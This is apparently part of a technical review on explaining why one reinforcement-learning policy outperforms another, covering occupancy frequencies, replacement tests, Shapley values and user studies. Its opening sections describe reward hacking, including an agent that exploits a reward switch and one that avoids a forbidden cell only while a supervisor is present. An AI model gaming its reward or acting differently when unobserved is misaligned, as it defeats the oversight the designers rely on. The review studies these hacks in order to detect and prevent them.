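The distance between two policies' occupancy frequencies doesn't depend on which reward the designer intends. In the grid, the distance is the same whether the intended penalty per move is 0.01 or 0.04, but which policy is better depends on that penalty. Penalising a policy for its distance from another can therefore suppress good behaviour as well as bad.

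Opryshko and colleagues tested how often this happens. In each of four small grid tasks, they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a good policy that used the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight λ that would rank the good policy above the other two. If the hacking policy's visits are further from the safe policy's than the good policy's are, λ must satisfy

(J_hack − J_good)/(D_hack − D_good) < λ < (J_good − J_safe)/D_good

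Here J is the return under the training reward and D is the distance from the safe policy's visits. The weight must be large enough to cancel the hacking policy's extra reward but small enough that the good policy still scores higher than the safe one.

Often no such weight existed. They tried two distances and two ways of adding randomness to the policies on each of the four tasks, which gave 16 combinations. In 9 of these, no weight worked for any of the ten training runs. All four combinations failed in a task where the agent should collect diamonds rather than rocks. That task has a switch that changes the training reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although a rock is still worth −1 to the designer. Valuing the visits under the intended reward exposes this hack immediately, because each step that earns +10 in training should earn −1.

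One of the four tasks was a version of the tomato grid, where Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the penalty's success depends on how far the reference policy is from good behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues also compared finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty, and they were arguing for their own safeguard.

When the intended reward is unknown, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) evaluates a policy's visits using the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and the distance between cars, the weights in this worst case show which features the policy might be exploiting. A designer can use these weights to revise the proxy, but they indicate only what could be wrong,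 because the intended reward may be nothing like the worst one.

Policies trained against these worst cases had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as one would expect from training on the same measure. They also remained competitive on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in the earlier method. Its policies still visited places that the reference policy rarely or never visits, because the network that estimates the ratio of visits had too little training. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar state-action pairs, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

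### What identical frequencies leave open

If two policies have identical state-action frequencies from the same start, they have the same value under every reward that depends only on states and actions. If the frequencies are close and every reward is between -1 and 1, the values can't differ by more than the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. An engineer can therefore rule out a large difference in value under the intended reward without knowing what that reward is.

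*How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related bound that gives less weight to moving visits between similar states than between very different ones. The bound assumes that similar states have similar rewards, so it is less useful in the grid, where a single step from (2,1) can lead into the lava.

These guarantees require counts of what really happened. In Opryshko and colleagues' tomato grid, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato to the agent. Their safeguard worked only when they gave it a model that tracked the actual tomatoes. Likewise, an engineer who counts states from the agent's observations would record many visits to well-watered gardens and miss the hack.

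The guarantees also don't cover states that neither policy reached. Bergerault and colleagues prove that two policies with identical state-action frequencies have the same action probabilities in every state they visit. In a game, an opponent may be able to steer play into a state that neither policy visited.

If the cautious policy in the grid moved up instead of down in the bottom right corner, (3,0), its occupancy frequencies from the usual start would not change. But the policy's value for an agent that starts in that corner would fall from 0.656 to −0.800, because the agent would end in the lava eight times out of nine.

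Another of Opryshko and colleagues' tasks shows how this could affect a safety test. The shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, and the training reward penalises entering it only if a supervisor is present. If the engineer tests only with the supervisor present, an agent that always avoids the cell and one that avoids it only under supervision can have the same frequencies.

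## How can such an explanation be tested?

Even when its frequencies are correct, an explanation of a value difference can fail in two ways. The policies' moves in the states it names may not account for the difference, or people may not understand the explanation well enough to use it. An engineer can check for the first failure by changing the policies and measuring their values again, but checking for the second requires a study with people. The grid figures below are again original calculations.

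### Exchanging moves in the named states

If the moves in certain states account for the value difference, replacing the moves in only those states should change the value by about that much. To run this replacement test, the engineer copies the cautious policy π0, gives the copy the shortest-path policy π1's moves in the named cells, and calculates its value from the start state. In the reverse test, the engineer copies π1 and gives the copy π0's moves in the same cells.

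The table shows the result of changing one cell at a time. The whole difference to explain is 0.0284.

| Cell changed | Value lost when π0 takes π1's move | Value gained when π1 takes π0's move |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.0901 | 0.0201 |
| (2,0) | 0.0046 | −0.0260 |
| (3,0) | 0 | 0.0006 |
| (2,1) | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |

Giving π0 a single move from π1, the move right in (1,0), lowers its value more than three times as much as giving it all four. The agent moves right from (1,0) to (2,0), where π0's move sends it back. It can leave this loop only by slipping up from (2,0) into (2,1), the cell beside the lava. There it pushes into the wall until it slips either up to the top row or down to (2,0) again. Without discounting, an agent in (1,0) needs about 51 moves on average to get to the top row.

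The performance difference lemma explains the size of this loss. Moving right once in (1,0) and then following π0 lowers the value by 0.0383. The altered policy makes 2.35 discounted visits to (1,0), so its total loss is 0.0901. The shortest-path policy makes only 0.153 discounted visits there because it doesn't turn back in (2,0).

The sign of a move's advantage shows which way the value can change if the policy switches to that move, but the size of the advantage doesn't show by how much, because the switch can greatly alter how often the agent returns to the state.

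The reverse test is more useful for repairing π1. Changing (1,0) recovers 71 per cent of the difference, while changing (2,0) creates the same back-and-forth movement and makes π1 worse. In the split by decision with π1's advantages, (1,0) ranked first and (2,0) had a negative share, so an engineer who followed it would have chosen the right repair. With π0's advantages, (2,1) ranked first, but changing that cell alone recovers only about 10 per cent.

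Testing cells together gives different results from testing them one at a time. If π0 takes π1's moves in both (1,0) and (2,0), it loses 0.0238, far less than it loses from (1,0) alone. This is 84 per cent of the 0.0284 difference, and the reverse test recovers 71 per cent. With (2,1) added, the figures are 98 and 100 per cent, so an explanation that names these three cells passes in both directions. Checking both directions is useful because a loss close to 0.0284 in one of them could be a coincidence.

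The replacement test can't check a split by reward, because such a split can assign part of the value difference to places like the lava, where the agent takes no action that could be replaced. Setting the lava's reward to zero would only repeat the arithmetic of the split.

### What switching policies shows about causes

Lee says his method, which switches policies at a chosen state, "provides a causal account" of a policy's outcome. The claim is reasonable because switching is a real intervention on the policy.

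The result applies only to that particular switch, though. The table compares three ways of introducing π1's behaviour into π0 at a cell.

| What changes in π0 | Loss at (1,0) | Loss at (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| It takes π1's move on the first visit only | 0.0059 | 0.0068 |
| It takes π1's move on every visit | 0.0901 | 0.0083 |
| π1 takes over completely from the first visit | 0.0293 | 0.0083 |

An engineer could carry out any of these interventions in a simulator, but which cell matters more depends on the intervention, and the loss at (1,0) varies by a factor of 15. At (2,1), the last two rows are equal because an agent that moves up from there reaches no other cell where the policies differ.

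So Lee's figure of 0.029 for (1,0) describes the effect of handing control to π1 there, not the effect of moving right.

### Ranking decisions by random replacement

The policies differ in four cells of the grid, which gives 16 combinations of their moves. Twenty such cells would give more than a million, so an engineer working on a larger task has to test a sample of them.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) takes its sampling method from software testing, where programmers look for faulty code by comparing successful and failed runs. The program runs the policy many times. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, the program has a fixed chance, 20 per cent in most of the experiments, of replacing the policy's choice in that state with a default action for the rest of the run. The default might be to repeat the previous action. Each run passes or fails according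 to a condition such as earning more than a certain reward. The program then ranks the states by how strongly success depends on following the policy there.

To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues keep the policy's own choices in the highest-ranked states and use the default action everywhere else. They then count the states where they must keep the policy's choices to recover 90 per cent of its original performance. The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the percentage of steps on which the simplified policy still makes the original policy's choice.

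| Task | States needed, using the ranking | States needed, in random order | Steps using the original policy, with the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% |

The CartPole result is impressive because the policy's own choices are needed on less than a quarter of the steps. The Demon Attack result is less impressive. The 20 per cent of states where the policy keeps its own choices include almost all the states it visits, so its behaviour is hardly any simpler.

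In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the simplified policy never recovered 90 per cent of the original policy's performance. The worst case was Boxing, where 75 per cent of the states the agent visited had not come up during the ranking. The comparison with random order also somewhat favours the rankings, because Pouget and colleagues use four ranking formulas and report the best at each point.

They found the same kind of interaction as in the grid. Restoring the policy's choice in one state can send the agent to other states where the default still applies, and it may then fail. Performance therefore sometimes falls as they restore more states. Their graphs show the best performance achieved with at most a given percentage of states restored, which is reasonable for choosing a simplified policy but hides these falls.

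Pouget and colleagues also tried ranking states by how often the agent visits them, which matters for explanations based on occupancy frequencies. Ranking by visits did much worse than their own ranking, measured by how many steps still needed the original policy. In CartPole, the pole is usually near the centre, but the decisions that matter most come when it is close to falling.

An engineer could adapt the method to compare two policies, because the default action can come from a complete policy, such as π1. Pouget and colleagues tested only repeated and random actions as defaults. They also compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one and found that the two agreed in about 80 per cent of the top-ranked tenth of states and 64 per cent of all states. The decisions that matter most against a simple default may therefore be ones that both policies get right, and these can't explain the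 difference between the policies.

The result also depends on the replacement rate. In the grid, giving π0 the move up in (2,1) lowers its value by 0.0083 if no other cell changes. If each of the other three cells also has a 20 per cent chance of changing, the average loss is only 0.0003. At 50 per cent, the same move raises the value by 0.0052 on average, because it helps an agent trapped between (1,0) and (2,0) to escape.

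The method requires no retraining, but it requires a simulator and many runs. Pouget and colleagues used 5,000 runs each for CartPole and MiniGrid, and computing a ranking took about 10 to 36 minutes, depending on the task.

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) measures the effect of a decision more directly. It compares the expected return after the policy's action with the average after a random action at the same step, leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. In 20 MiniGrid environments with lava, this method performed about as well as the earlier one. It is easier to interpret because each score is the effect of one specific change. But the paper leaves interactions between decisions to future research, and in the grid these interactions are larger than the difference to be explained.

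### Averaging over every order of replacement

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, account for interactions by averaging over them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) describe players who join a team one at a time. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the team's result when that player joins, over every possible joining order.

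They give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third, despite the difference in seats.

In the grid, the players can be the four cells where the policies differ. A cell joins when π1's move replaces π0's there. If the order is (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (3,0), the first replacement lowers the value by 0.0901, the second raises it by 0.0663 by ending the back-and-forth movement, and the last two lower it by 0.0039 and 0.0006. In the opposite order, replacing the moves at (3,0) and (2,0) has no effect, while the replacements at (2,1) and (1,0) lower the value by 0.0083 and 0.0201. In both orders, the changes add up to the value difference, apart from rounding.

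The averages over all 24 orders are:

| Cell | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.0477 |
| (2,0) | −0.0180 |
| (3,0) | 0.0004 |
| (2,1) | −0.0016 |

Shapley values solve one problem with the split by decision, whose shares depend on which policy supplies the advantages. They are the same whether one starts with π0 and adds π1's moves or starts with π1 and adds π0's. Beechey and colleagues also cite a proof that no other rule satisfies the same four fairness conditions, which include that the shares add up to the whole result and that a player who never makes a difference receives nothing.

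But the numbers are hard to use. The negative value for (2,1) suggests that π1 acts slightly better than π0 beside the lava, although changing π0 only to move up there lowers its value. The average includes intermediate policies that trap the agent between (1,0) and (2,0), which neither π0 nor π1 does, and moving up helps those policies. The fairness conditions don't require the intermediate policies to be worth running.

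An exact calculation also needs the value of every combination of replacements. The number of combinations doubles with each added state, so large tasks would require sampling replacement orders or grouping states.

Beechey and colleagues apply Shapley values to the features of a state, such as a vehicle's speed, rather than using them to divide a value difference among states. Their method shows how much each feature influences the agent's behaviour, its outcomes or predictions of those outcomes. This requires specifying what the agent would do with some features hidden, but a trained policy usually has no defined response to incomplete information. *ReShap* (2026) uses the common solution of averaging over values of the hidden features that are plausible given the visible ones.

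Replacing moves avoids this difficulty because every mixture of two complete policies is a policy the agent can run. But the mixture may take the agent to states where neither policy had much training.

### Assigning responsibility

Another approach measures how close each decision came to being decisive. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a cause's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause.

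Suppose the outcome is that π1's value is below 0.86. Changing the move in (1,0) is enough to raise the value to 0.8637, so k is zero and (1,0) has a responsibility of 1. The other cells have a responsibility of 0, because no combination of changes makes the outcome depend on them. If the threshold is 0.868 instead, (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1) each have a responsibility of one third, because the outcome depends on any one of them only after the engineer has changed the other two. The responsibilities can therefore depend heavily on a threshold that someone has to choose.

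In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) use responsibility to explain why an agent takes an action. They build a causal model of the calculation that produces the optimal policy, then look for the variables whose current values caused the action. These variables can be state features, rewards or other parts of the decision process. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, works with several definitions of responsibility.

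They criticise Shapley-based methods for giving each input a separate value, which doesn't show the effect of changing several inputs at once. The grid supports this criticism. The −0.0180 for (2,0) takes combinations into account, but it doesn't show that the move in (2,0) matters mainly because of the move in (1,0).

Nashed and colleagues say that exact analysis often takes too much computation, so they also develop approximations and study their sampling errors. Their method explains the actions of one agent, so it would need adapting to explain a value difference between two policies.

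For two policies that differ in only a few states, a table of single and paired replacements is probably more useful than either kind of score. For four cells, the table needs only four single and six paired replacements in each direction, and it would show directly that (1,0) and (2,0) have to be changed together.

### Studies that asked what people prefer

None of these tests shows whether a person can use the explanation. In the user studies covered here, only Khan and colleagues showed participants occupancy frequencies, and those were simple probabilities of completing a degree requirement. In the summary of his dissertation, Lee describes demonstrations on benchmark tasks but no user study.

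van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, came close to comparing visits under two policies. A user asks why the agent didn't take some other route, and the program turns the suggestion into a second policy. It simulates both policies and describes the results in familiar terms, such as being next to a forest or falling into a trap. The explanation lists the consequences that one policy has and the other doesn't.

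Such a list can leave out what matters because it doesn't show how often anything happens. In the simplest version, the program follows only the most likely path of each policy. In the grid, that path is the same for both policies, up the left column and along the top row, so the program would find no difference between them. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest building a Markov chain instead, which would keep the less likely outcomes.

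Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for a small navigation task and asked which helped them more. Participants preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and they liked having plenty of information. The researchers note that single-action explanations may have seemed trivial because the best action was usually obvious. They didn't test whether either kind improved understanding.

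Nashed and colleagues also ran two studies of preferences. In the first, participants significantly preferred explanations based on causal reasoning to those from existing methods. In the second, the researchers examined whether preferences for explanations in autonomous driving change with how much control the user has over the vehicle. These results help with choosing a style of explanation, but people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them make better decisions.

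### Studies that tested what people could do

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) tested whether people could pick the better of two agents. Their program runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it lets the second agent continue for several steps, then returns it to the first agent's path. It selects the disagreements that lead the agents to states with very different estimated values, and shows them as short video clips. Harmless disagreements, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right, therefore rank low.

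In the first experiment, 74 people watched three agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw clips of disagreements and the other saw a separate summary of each agent's most important moments. The group that saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often in all three pairings.

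In the second experiment, 45 people judged which of two highway-driving agents showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. The disagreement clips led to significantly better answers for only one pair of agents. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to the other summary, which by chance showed one agent only in the bottom lane.

Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary in either experiment. The Frogger group that saw disagreements was much more accurate but not significantly more confident, so asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing them.

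These results support showing people where two policies disagree, as the split by first disagreement does. But the clips didn't include frequencies, so a viewer who saw five dramatic disagreements couldn't tell whether they happen in every run or in one run out of a hundred. Frequencies matter less for picking the better agent than for understanding how much each disagreement contributes to the difference in value.

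*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a less encouraging result for comparisons. Participants used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action, to predict an agent's next move in a maze. A complete tree always ended in one of the agent's moves, while a contrastive tree sometimes ended in "same as Alice", a player whose simple strategy the participants had memorised.

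Of 87 people, 36 failed the practice questions, which left 51 in the analysis. Each answered four questions with each type of tree. The small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints and the large ones 9 or 10.

| Sizes of the two trees | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete tree easier |
| Both large | Complete tree faster | No significant difference |
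| Complete tree smaller | Complete tree faster | Complete tree easier |
| Contrastive tree smaller | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size. (For the case where both trees were large, the main text gives a p-value 100 times larger than the appendix does. The appendix figure fits the reported test statistic, and the result is significant either way.)

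Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping a second policy in mind takes extra effort. This could also affect explanations of a value difference, which require readers to follow two policies at once. But participants in their study predicted moves and weren't asked to explain why one policy was better, which requires a comparison. A complete tree might also have been harder to use than a short contrastive one if it had been much larger.

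Luss and colleagues tested whether their groups of states, which are based on the agent's likely movements, help people recognise a policy's goal. Participants saw explanations of two Pac-Man policies, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost, and had to say which policy each explanation described. They answered ten questions with these groups and ten with groups based on the agent's actions. After the researchers removed 5 of the 37 responses as probable duplicates, participants were significantly more accurate with the movement-based groups (p = 0.01). They chose "unclear" for less than 5 per cent of the movement-based explanations, compared with more than 25 per cent of the action-based ones.

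This suggests that grouping states by movement could make occupancy frequencies easier to understand too, though the study didn't include them. Participants also chose between only two policies, which had very different goals. Explaining why two policies with the same goal differ slightly in value is a harder task.

### Using replacements as the answer key

A user study of occupancy explanations could use the replacement test to score participants' answers. Participants would see the grid and both policies, then choose one cell where π1 would take the cautious policy's move instead of its own. The best answer is (1,0), which gains 0.0201, and the worst is (2,0), which loses 0.0260. Because each answer would have a measurable result, the researchers wouldn't have to rely on participants' opinions of the explanation.

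One group would see only the two policies' values. Other groups would also see either the arrival counts, one of the splits by decision, or the switching impacts. Comparing the groups would show whether an exact explanation can still lead people to the wrong repair. The split with π0's advantages might do this by drawing attention to (2,1). Another group should receive a plausible but false explanation, to test whether people can reject it.

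If half the participants would choose correctly without an explanation and three quarters with one, a study would need about 58 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 per cent significance level. Researchers could then ask the same participants to predict what happens if π1 changes both (1,0) and (2,0), to test whether they understand that the cells interact.
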